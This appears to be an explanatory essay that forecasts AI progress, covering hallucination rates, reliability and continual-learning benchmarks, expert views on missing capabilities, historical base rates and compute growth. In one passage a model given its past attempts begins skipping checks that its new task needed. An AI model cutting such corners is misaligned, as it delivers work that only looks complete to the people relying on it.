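People who argue about whether hallucination can be solved often have different aims in mind. A developer might want a model to make fewer errors, to abstain when it doesn't know, or never to make an error. Progress on one aim may not bring progress on the others.

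None of the theorems implies that errors can't become rarer. The minimum error rate that Kalai and Vempala proved applies to calibrated models and to facts that appear once in the training data, and a developer can get below it by training the model to abstain or by giving it a source to consult. The measurements mostly show errors falling. Larger models and web search, which developers already know how to provide, both reduced errors on HalluHard. The results on HalluWorld's hardest tasks are a reason not to assume that every kind of error will become rarer.

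Honest abstention has changed fastest, and it is fully compatible with the theory. It doesn't come automatically with greater knowledge. GPT-5.5 led on accuracy but still answered almost every question it didn't know the answer to. Developers have to train models to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues' proposal would make that worthwhile by changing how models are scored, without requiring a new kind of model. However, a cautious model will sometimes withhold an answer it would have got right. Reasoning doesn't reliably increase abstention either. Fan and colleagues found that it made GPT-5.2 abstain more but made DeepSeek's models abstain less.

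The theory rules out a model that answers every possible question and is never wrong, but not one that never errs within a narrow subject or one that abstains often enough. No broadly useful model in these tests came close to zero errors. Even if only 1% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, a report with 100 claims has a 63% chance of containing at least one false claim. A model may also sometimes miss easy questions that it usually gets right, so more knowledge alone wouldn't eliminate its errors.

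Huang's claim is wrong if it refers to errors in general. In February 2026, the lowest hallucination rate in Fan and colleagues' results was about 30%, and that April GPT-5.5 got more than a third of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong. Voss reports that, by June 2026, a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Wider use of AI and closer checking by courts also contribute to that count, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that hallucination has been solved.

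A promise to solve hallucination by a certain date can't be scored unless it specifies the questions and limits how often the model may abstain. For example, someone could predict that by the end of 2027 a model will get at least 70% of the questions in the current version of AA-Omniscience right and no more than 1% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon would be about 11 points short on right answers and about 4 points over the limit on wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 would be 2 points short on right answers but 21 points over the limit on wrong ones.

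## Whether other present failures need new methods

People who doubt that scaling is enough often point to three failures besides hallucination. Language models answer an easy question correctly one time and wrongly the next, they misread pictures, and they don't learn from experience after training ends. More compute seems to help much more with some of these failures than with others.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

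*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models solve easy problems, whereas most benchmarks test how hard a problem they can solve. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, collected mistakes by models that people had shared on social media, sorted them by the skill involved and wrote new questions for each skill. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

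The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of four closely related versions of one task. A model passes a family only if it answers every version correctly on each of four attempts, 16 correct answers in all. The researchers compared this strict score with a lenient one that requires only one success in four attempts.

The test covered 18 models. The top five got 96% to 98% of individual answers right and scored 100% on the lenient measure, but averaged 85.8% on the strict one. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At the other end, one model scored almost 99% on the lenient measure but only 18.6% on the strict one, so it could do nearly all the tasks but did fewer than a fifth of them dependably.

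A model that gets 97% of answers right, with its errors scattered at random, would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The top five averaged 85.8%, so their errors must be bunched together. At 97%, a model gives about 65 wrong answers in the whole exam. At that average, these fall in only about 19 families, with three or four wrong answers out of 16 in each.

Existing methods might fix some of these errors. If the three or four wrong answers are spread across different versions of the task, a developer could use more compute to have the model answer each version several times and submit its most common answer, as Google did with Minerva. If they are all on one version, the most common answer to that version could still be wrong.

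The scores don't show how often models get ordinary easy questions wrong, because the researchers chose questions that models had already got wrong. In May and June 2026 they tried each candidate question four times on five models, and kept it only if at least one model made at least one mistake. This also favours newer models, since some of those mistakes were bad luck and would not happen again. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months, some of which may come from this effect. Two of the five models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so questions that only OpenAI's models get wrong were less likely to be included, which may have helped OpenAI's models reach the top.

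A model can also become more dependable in one way and less so in another. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and describes this as the return of a weakness that had seemed to be gone. This is one commentator's view, but an exam of clear questions with short answers could not have detected the problem.

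### Why more reasoning helps less with pictures

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. That share depends partly on how many of the questions have pictures, so by itself it is weak evidence of how poor the models' vision is. Kelly and colleagues also found that reasoning for longer before answering helped models a great deal on text and symbolic tasks, such as rearranging symbols by a fixed rule, but far less on pictures.

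A likely explanation is that reasoning can only use what the model has already taken from the picture. A model that has to find the third letter of a written word can spell the word out and check its work. But the network turns a picture into numbers before it reasons about it. If those numbers don't record the faint steam above a mug, more reasoning won't help the model find it. The experiment measured only the model's answers, so this explanation remains a guess.

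The result concerns the compute used to run a model, not to train it. More training on pictures, which is an existing method, might still remove most of these errors. Developers could also give the model a program that enlarges part of an image, so that it could re-examine the image as well as reason for longer. The result is therefore evidence against longer reasoning as a remedy for poor vision, but it doesn't show that vision needs a breakthrough.

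Robots provide a harder test, because a model has to act on what it sees. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a November 2026 test by Artificial Analysis in which nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. All nine got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse, but none put any laundry into a washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed only five dishes in the rack. The main difficulty was grasping. When the robot did get a box onto a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

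These failures look like the lack of physical understanding that LeCun has long described, but the scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 46.1 out of 100, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0. Some of the difficulty also lies outside the model. In a separate experiment with real robotic arms, the company Robocurve gave Astra better control software, which could adjust the speed of movements and send several commands at once. The same model went from standing three bottles upright in 5 out of 10 attempts to succeeding in all 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

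### What is missing after training

Language models lack an ability that researchers call continual learning. A developer stops adjusting a model's connections before releasing it. If a user corrects the model on Monday, it can use the correction for the rest of that conversation, but a new conversation on Tuesday starts with the same network as before. A new employee who had to relearn the office's filing system every morning would have a similar problem, however clever they were.

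Developers can work around this in several ways. They can put a record of earlier work into the model's context, the text it reads before it answers. This needs no training and takes effect immediately, but the context has a maximum length, and the model must process all of it each time. They can also have the model write notes and read them later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects, so Astra's score of 62.7% already includes some help of this kind.

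The remaining option is to retrain the model on data from its use. Trajectory, a company with 18 employees, sells software that collects feedback on a customer's model and automatically retrains the model. Inc. Russia reports that investors recently valued the company at $300 million and that its customers include Nvidia and the legal AI company Harvey. This shows that businesses want models that improve with use, but the claims about how well the software works come from Trajectory.

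Retraining has drawbacks besides the compute it uses. An update that helps with one task can make the model worse at another. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the largest drawback is the loss of certification. After a model's release, people run benchmarks on it, look for dangerous behaviour, test it with other software and sometimes obtain outside approval. All of that work applies to one exact set of connection strengths, so somebody has to repeat it when they change. Even a perfect learning method would leave this problem, so a lack of technical knowledge isn't the only reason commercial models don't learn continually.

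### How much models learn from experience

To measure learning from experience, a researcher has to separate it from ability that the model already had. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, did this by running each system twice, once with access to its earlier work and once without. They then calculated:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

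A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it had left to gain, or 25%.

One of their six tests has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The researchers gave its columns unhelpful names and stored some prices in cents and others in dollars. The system can make up to 15 lookups before answering each question and scores higher for using fewer, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, so some of what the system has learned is no longer true.

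The best system, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context, gained 25.4% and beat every system built on the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. A more capable model therefore doesn't always learn more from experience. The same Sonnet model gained only 18.2% when it kept notes instead. A more elaborate memory system called ACE gained 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 for a full run. Systems often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed that they were wrong, and they gave too much weight to the most recent events.

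The 25.4% slightly understates the models' ability, because even a perfect learner would score below the maximum on the first few questions, before it had learned anything. The models also date from before June 2026. Still, no system came close to using most of its experience, and the methods designed for memory did worse than rereading everything.

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) directly compared context with retraining. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 109 tasks from four settings, such as repairing one software project or measuring temperatures in a simulated laboratory. The model attempted each task before learning from it, so its score reflected only what it had learned from earlier tasks. It then learned from its attempts and an automatic grader's verdicts.

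The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without learning and 49.4% with its best earlier attempts in the context. Adding reinforcement learning, which changed the model's connections after each round of attempts, raised this to 51.6%. By Asawa and colleagues' formula, these are gains of about 29% and 32%. Nine tenths of the improvement came from the context, through a technique that language models have had since GPT-3.

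The small extra gain from reinforcement learning came with a change in behaviour. When the model could read past attempts, it looked fewer things up, but it also began to skip checks that the new task needed. Reinforcement learning restored some of those checks while keeping lookups low. Mirtaheri and colleagues take this as a reason to study the two methods together.

Real jobs are harder than this test in at least two ways. The longest sequence had 44 tasks, while a year in a job involves thousands, far more than a context could hold. The model also made 16 attempts at a task at once and learned from the grader which had worked, whereas most workers get one attempt and sometimes never learn whether it worked. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) offers some evidence on longer-lasting learning. Methods that change only the prompt adapted quickly to each new stage but did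 worse on later tasks. Online reinforcement learning was best at learning facts that had changed, though misleading feedback could disrupt it. The paper concludes that continual learning consists of several abilities that need different methods, so one invention is less likely to provide them all.

### What experts think is missing

Several well-known researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a capable person can, needs something present methods lack, but they disagree about what is missing.

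LeCun gives the most radical answer. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. These systems learn to predict how a situation will change, in an abstract form that leaves out unpredictable detail, and use the predictions to plan. His prediction about the object on a table failed, but robots still have trouble with laundry, which is more consistent with his wider doubts about learning from text alone.

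Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among the earliest and strongest believers in scaling. In November 2025 he said that the field was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research, mainly because models generalise much worse than people. They can excel at programming contests yet bring back one bug while fixing another on an ordinary job. He added soon afterwards that more scaling would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing. His change of mind is therefore not a forecast that benchmark scores will level off.

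Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, takes a position between these camps. Around the end of 2025 he argued for pushing scaling as far as it will go, but guessed that AGI would also need one or two more breakthroughs. He has named inconsistency and the lack of continual learning among the gaps in current models, and an exam from his company has since measured inconsistency.

Andrej Karpathy, who formerly worked at OpenAI and Tesla, said in October 2025 that useful AI colleagues were about a decade away, partly because nobody can tell a model something once and expect it to remember. He was also unimpressed by the code that AI agents wrote for his own projects. By January 2026, he reported that agents were writing about 80% of his code. He had changed his mind within months about how well agents could code, but not necessarily about the abilities he thought models lacked, such as memory.

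Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed both Sutskever and Karpathy, has made the fullest case about continual learning. In June 2025 he compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next student. No instructions would be good enough, because people learn the saxophone by practising. In December 2025 he still thought human-level learning on the job could take another five to ten years, but he expected it to come in stages, as learning from context had done after GPT-3.

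Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disagrees that these gaps require a separate breakthrough. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he pointed out that critics had said language models could handle grammar but not meaning, and later that they couldn't reason. Such barriers, he said, tended to disappear as training grew. He argued that continual learning might follow the same pattern, because a model trained on enough kinds of work may need little further learning on the job, and a long context can supply much of the rest. He also thought researchers might soon solve the problem directly.

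The 2026 tests partly support both arguments. Amodei can point out that plain context, an old technique, produced the largest gain for Mirtaheri and colleagues. Patel can reply that the best system of Asawa and colleagues achieved only a quarter of the possible gain, over far fewer tasks than a person faces in a year. A fairer test would give a model and a new employee the same job for six months and compare how much each improved. Until someone runs such a test, the choice between these views depends largely on how well results from short tests apply to longer ones.

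These experts also have money or reputations at stake, so their reasons matter more than their confidence. Amodei sells language models, and LeCun and Sutskever run companies whose value depends on finding something better.

### The AAAI survey

A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed a much larger group of researchers for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

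With 475 answers, the margin of error from chance is only about four points. The wording is a much larger source of doubt, because the report came out six months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, and a respondent might have counted such models either as a scaled-up version of current approaches or as something new. The people who chose to respond may also differ from researchers in general, and academics have less direct experience of the largest training runs than company staff do.

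The survey didn't cover whether progress is about to stop, though critics of AI companies sometimes cite the 76% as evidence that it is. Someone can expect rapid progress for years and still think that scaling alone won't produce AGI, as Sutskever does. The survey question also didn't cover whether vision or consistency would improve.

### Whether breakthroughs are part of the trend

Astral Codex Ten argues that forecasters can extrapolate progress whether or not it needs new methods. This argument is strongest if new methods arrive as a steady stream of small improvements, as many have in the past. In one public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, programmers made training 15 times faster through 21 separate improvements, averaging about 14% each. They changed almost every part of the process, and no single idea was essential to the total.

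Even the transformer developed gradually. Researchers were using attention, its central mechanism, in translation programs three years before the transformer appeared, and other components came from different projects. A chart of the best models' error at predicting text shows no obvious sudden drop when transformers arrived, although the error may have begun to fall faster.

Sceptics reply that important technologies often come from a different line of work, as the car did not come from improving the horse. But overall performance can rise smoothly even when the technology behind it changes completely, because a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one and replaces it once it is a little better. The first cars, for example, were only slightly better than horses. If LeCun's world models eventually replace language models, a broad index of AI capabilities might show little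 more than a change in slope.

That is a good argument for extrapolating a broad index, but a weak one for predicting when a particular failure will be fixed. Suppose that useful inventions arrive at random, one every two years on average, and that each fixes one of three failures, with equal probability. Over four years, the probability of at least one invention is 86%, but the probability that a failure named in advance is fixed is only 49%, and the probability that all three are fixed is about 12%.

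Some failures are more likely to be solved than others. Companies work hardest on the ones that lose them customers, which improves the odds of achieving continual learning and dependable answers. Problems also differ in how easily researchers can tell whether an idea has worked. A developer can check a model's answer about a picture of coffee mugs in a second, so a team can try hundreds of ideas for improving its vision. Finding out whether a model learns well over a year in a job could take a year, and the result might depend on the job.

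## Historical base rates and how to apply them to the remaining gaps

A forecaster can estimate how soon somebody will fix a particular failure by looking at how often similar things happened before. This frequency is called a *base rate*, and it depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as comparable. The history of technology provides one reference class, and AI benchmarks provide another.

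### Jumps in the history of technology

From about 2015 to 2020, researchers at AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in past technologies, to help judge how likely one is in AI. Their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that they collected about ninety suggestions, many in reply to questions they had posted online, and pursued those they could find data on. Discover reports that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples.

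A jump in a record can be measured in years of past progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives a real case. The longest suspension bridge span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres, about 130 years of progress at that rate.

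The researchers called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to put the new point well outside any plausible continuation of it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, gives these totals for 38 trends:

| | Jumps of over 10 years | Jumps of over 100 years | Robust jumps of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
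| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Just ten events produced the 14 robust jumps worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. The first nuclear weapons, for example, brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress in the energy released per unit weight of explosive. On average, these jumps made up 14% of the total progress in a trend, so most progress came in smaller steps.

The size of a jump can depend heavily on the curve a researcher fits to the earlier points. The SS Great Eastern, an enormous steamship of the 1850s, was around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes grew exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they followed a steeper curve that also fits the data.

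### Objections to the sample

AI Impacts found robust jumps of more than a century's progress in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%. Because it asked people for examples of sudden progress, the rate for trends chosen at random should be lower, and AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound.

A reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* made a harsher version of the objection, arguing that anyone can reach any conclusion from history by picking the right technology. One defence is to use a list someone else compiled for another purpose. *A prior for technological discontinuities* does this with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author read about each one and judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had a big jump. He guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 of 50, or 8%.

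These were quick personal judgements, but a reply from an AI Impacts researcher allows a partial check. The researcher noted that the two projects had eight technologies in common. The essay listed seven of the eight as plausible big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three. If the same share of the other big jumps were confirmed, about 5 of the 50 technologies would remain, close to the essay's guess. A figure near 10% is therefore more believable than 32% for an ordinary technology, though both are based on small numbers.

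AI Impacts wasn't convinced by any argument that AI is more prone to large jumps than other technologies, but called the question open. The essay raised its estimate for AI from about 10% to 30%, with the caveat that the adjustment had no principled basis.

### Why these jumps are a poor guide to AI

AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of past progress in the ratings of chess programs or in image recognition, even when the neural network AlexNet made its famous gain in 2012. This is weak evidence that AI progresses steadily, because years of past progress are a poor unit for something that improves so fast. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a ten-year jump would have to be about a billionfold. A model that could suddenly do tasks ten times as long would be only 13 months ahead of the trend.

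Readers of *A prior for technological discontinuities* noticed the same thing about spending. One calculated that when leading AI projects cost about $100 million, a $1 trillion government project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in compute. Jumps that matter to users can be common even if large jumps are rare by AI Impacts' measure.

The study's more useful lesson is that progress can speed up after a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when it jumped by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts puts the rate after the jump at 5.7 degrees a year. The record for aircraft speed rose by 16 miles an hour each year before a jump in 1956, and by 129 afterwards. The Epoch Capabilities Index also began rising faster when reasoning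 models arrived. A forecaster who sees a jump should therefore consider that the old rate may no longer hold, which the experts who predicted METR's time horizons in 2026 mostly failed to do.

### How long benchmarks last

The time a benchmark takes to saturate is a closer comparison for a specific failure than the size of a jump. In the table, a benchmark counts as finished once the best score has passed 90% or its publisher has abandoned it.

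| Benchmark | Launch | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI, first version | 2019 | 98% in 2026 | More than 6 years |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Above 90% by early 2025 | Under 5 years |
| MATH | March 2021 | 94.8% by the end of 2024 | Under 4 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | OpenAI gave it up in February 2026 | 18 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 97.6% in September 2026 | 14 months |
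| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 48.4% in February 2026 | Unfinished |

Business Data Solutions' *AI Benchmarks*, which summarises a 2025 Stanford University report, already lists MMLU and MATH as saturated. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The three older tests in the table took longer, and the two newest saturated tests took less than two years.

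Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert questions in many subjects. Its developers made it because models had passed 90% on MMLU, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and other contributors. The best model at launch, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the developers thought a score above 50% by the end of 2025 was plausible, and that the best score on 12 February 2026 was 48.4%. On the logarithmic scale, the best score rose 2.3 units in about 13 months. At the same rate, it would reach about 90% in early 2027.

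Some of these lifetimes depend as much on the test as on the models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software repair tasks, and OpenAI audited the 138 that models often failed. The Decoder reported that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82 tasks, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that wrote only correct repairs might therefore have scored just 84%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so most of the remaining 19.1 points were probably unattainable. The audit also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses this benchmark as an example of a plateau caused by the test rather than the models.

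Test sets also change. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. This reduced Tier 4, the hardest part, from 50 problems to 43. The 97.6% score that QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) is on the smaller set. Even if all seven removed problems counted as failures, the score would be 84%, far above the 5% at launch. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that the developers cut the exam to 2,500 questions by removing those with errors or with answers that a web search could easily find. Models scored about the same afterwards.

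Akhtar and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 60 benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best model and the fifth best by the statistical uncertainty in that gap, and called the ratio R. Their saturation index is:

saturation = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models are tied and falls towards 0 as they separate. Akhtar and colleagues found that 29 of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or higher, which requires a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. The share was 42.9% for benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% for those over five, a difference that could easily be chance. Keeping the questions private didn't seem to help separate the top models, though only four benchmarks were private. Benchmarks written by experts did better than others of the same age.

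Models haven't mastered all of those 29 benchmarks. The index measures only whether a test still separates the top five models, so it can be high when all five score 50%. It also treats large tests as smaller than they are, counting 10,000 questions as 100. A test of that size would be labelled saturated if the five models scored between 48% and 52%, even though the real uncertainty is well under a point. The study is good evidence that benchmarks quickly stop separating the best models, but weaker evidence about how soon the underlying failures disappear.

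### From a record to a probability

Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician who derived it around 1800, turns a record like this into a probability. It assumes that before seeing any cases, the forecaster considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After s successes in n cases, the chance of success in the next one is:

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

The rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. This stops a forecaster who has seen two successes in two attempts from concluding that success is certain.

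Suppose people have declared ten comparable limits on language models, and models overcame eight of them within three years. The chance that models will overcome the next one within three years is then (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%. Ten cases leave the true rate quite uncertain, with a 90% chance that it lies between about 53% and 92%.

The real benchmarks give very different answers, depending on which of them the forecaster counts:

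| Reference class | Finished within three years | Chance for the next |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative record | 8 of 10 | 75% |
| All five finished benchmarks | 2 of 5 | 43% |
| Finished benchmarks launched since 2024 | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| The same, without SWE-bench Verified | 1 of 1 | 67% |
| Benchmarks launched more than three years ago | 0 of 3 | 20% |

The two recent benchmarks that are finished are a biased sample for judging a present failure, because a test launched in 2025 can be finished today only if models beat it quickly. Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-3 are still running. If both last three years, the record since 2024 will be 2 of 4 and the chance estimated from it 50%, but if models beat both within that time, the record will be 4 of 4 and the chance 83%.

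Counting only benchmarks that are more than three years old avoids this problem, because each has had its full three years. But all of those began before progress sped up in 2024, and there are only three, so adding one more changes the result considerably. According to Epoch AI's data, models had reached 92% by March 2023 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from October 2021. Including it makes the record 1 of 4 and raises the chance from 20% to 33%.

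Laplace's rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but the same few models broke most of these records, so five benchmarks provide less evidence than five separate technologies would.

### Biases in the record

Most of the known biases make limits look shorter-lived than they are. One arises because a benchmark is useful only if it separates today's models, so designers aim just beyond what the best ones can do. Humanity's Last Exam started at 8.3%, which is 4.6 units below 90% on the logarithmic scale. Closing that gap at the pace of the exam's first year would take a little over two years. A test on which the best model scored 0.01% would start 11.4 units below 90% and take more than five years at the same pace. Hardly anyone would publish such a test, because every model would appear to score zero.

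The record of predicted limits is also biased toward precise claims. A claim that models "don't really understand" has no date or test, so it never enters the record as a success or a failure. The limits that do enter have clear tests, which also give developers something to train against. A forecaster who applies this record to a vague weakness, such as poor judgement, assumes that vague weaknesses disappear as fast as precise ones.

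People best remember the limits that fell. If the illustrative record left out four limits that never fell, the true record would be 8 of 14, and the chance would drop from 75% to 56%. Forecasters can avoid this bias by working from a list of limits written before the results were known, as *A prior for technological discontinuities* used an existing list of technologies.

The failures that remain may also be the hardest. Suppose that half of all failures are easy, with a 60% chance of being solved each year, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. In the first year, 35% are solved. After three years, 92% of the remaining failures are hard, and only about 14% of the remaining failures are solved in the next year. A forecaster who used the first year's rate would be far too optimistic, even though each failure's chance of being solved had stayed the same.

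One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a change of this kind in November 2026. It tested Anthropic's newest model on jobs such as launching a small business, and found that the model's weaknesses were no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which made them harder to describe. Weaknesses that are hard to describe are also hard to test for. The article probably understates hallucination, though, given how many wrong answers the previous version of the model gave on AA-Omniscience.

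Building new tests may become too slow and expensive to keep up with models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over $1 million. At METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, it would cost $160,000, so the essay assumes much higher pay. The essay also raises the problem of build time. If a test takes a year to build, models may saturate it before it is finished, and the test's recorded lifetime would be zero.

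However, companies shift their effort to whatever models still fail at, so a hard problem may get far more attention in 2027 than it did in 2022, when easier ones remained.

### Growth in compute, spending and power

All these rates come from years when developers' compute and spending grew rapidly. They apply to the next three years only if that growth continues.

The growth in computing resources for AI has continued so far. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and equipment, 77% more than in 2025. According to Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026, the largest working AI data centre uses about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

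The case for a slowdown is mostly arithmetic. Another three years of 77% growth would take the four companies' investment to about $4 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the present US economy. If compute grew fivefold a year for two years and chips did not improve, developers would need about 24 gigawatts at one site. The power needed at any one site would actually be much lower, because chips do improve and developers can spread a training run over several sites. Still, growth this fast can't last long. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written essays on AI and compute, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. The date depends on how much investors will pay, so nobody can calculate it from these figures alone.

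Running costs are rising too. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from nine tests, but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. It produced almost four times as much text as the typical model. Part of the improvement in scores comes from using more compute per answer, so a model could pass a test at a price that few customers would pay.

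The case for acceleration is that AI now does some of the research. The best evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi cites this estimate in objecting to Anthropic's decision that its latest model had not crossed the company's second autonomy threshold. The estimate covers only gradable work, so it may not apply to a failure that is hard to test.

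A forecaster can account for either a slowdown or an acceleration by counting years of progress at the present speed instead of calendar years. Suppose progress continues at its present speed during 2027. The three years to the end of 2029 would contain two years of progress if the speed then halved, or five if it doubled. A limit with a 75% chance of being overcome in three years at the present speed has a 25% chance of remaining. If the risk is the same in every year of progress, the chance that the limit is overcome by the end of 2029 is 1 − 0.25^(2/3), or 60%, with the slowdown and 1 − 0.25^(5/3), or 90%, with the acceleration.

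### Working through one gap

The lack of continual learning is an example of how these considerations combine. AI Impacts takes a similar approach to jumps in progress, starting with how often they occur in technology generally before asking whether AI is different.

The forecaster first has to define a test. The best system on Continual Learning Bench in 2026 made 25.4% of the improvement that was possible from experience. A clear prediction would be that by the end of 2029 a commercially available model will reach 60% on the same tasks, for no more than $100 a run. Without the cost limit, a developer could pass the test with a system too expensive to use. The forecaster should also specify how to score the model if some tasks turn out to be faulty, for example by counting only the remaining tasks.

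The estimate also depends on the reference class. All five finished benchmarks together give 43%. The recent ones alone give 75%, but they are biased towards tests that were finished quickly. The old ones alone give 20%, but they come from a period of slower progress. Using all five is a reasonable compromise, although combining two unsuitable groups doesn't correct the problems with either.

Adjusting for inputs changes the 43% to about 31% if progress halves after 2027 and about 61% if it doubles. Changing the reference class as well widens the range to between 14% and 90%. A reasonable forecast is therefore a chance somewhat under one half, with a likely range of 30% to 60% and a warning that other defensible choices lead well outside it. The forecaster can narrow the range with evidence about the gap itself. For example, if the best system had reached 45% by the end of 2027, success by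 2029 would look much more likely than the base rate implied.

The same procedure is much less useful for the question employers care about, which is whether a model could learn a job over six months as well as a new employee. None of the benchmarks in the record tested work over that long a period or had such loosely defined answers. With no comparable cases, Laplace's rule gives (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 50%, which is just the forecaster's starting assumption.
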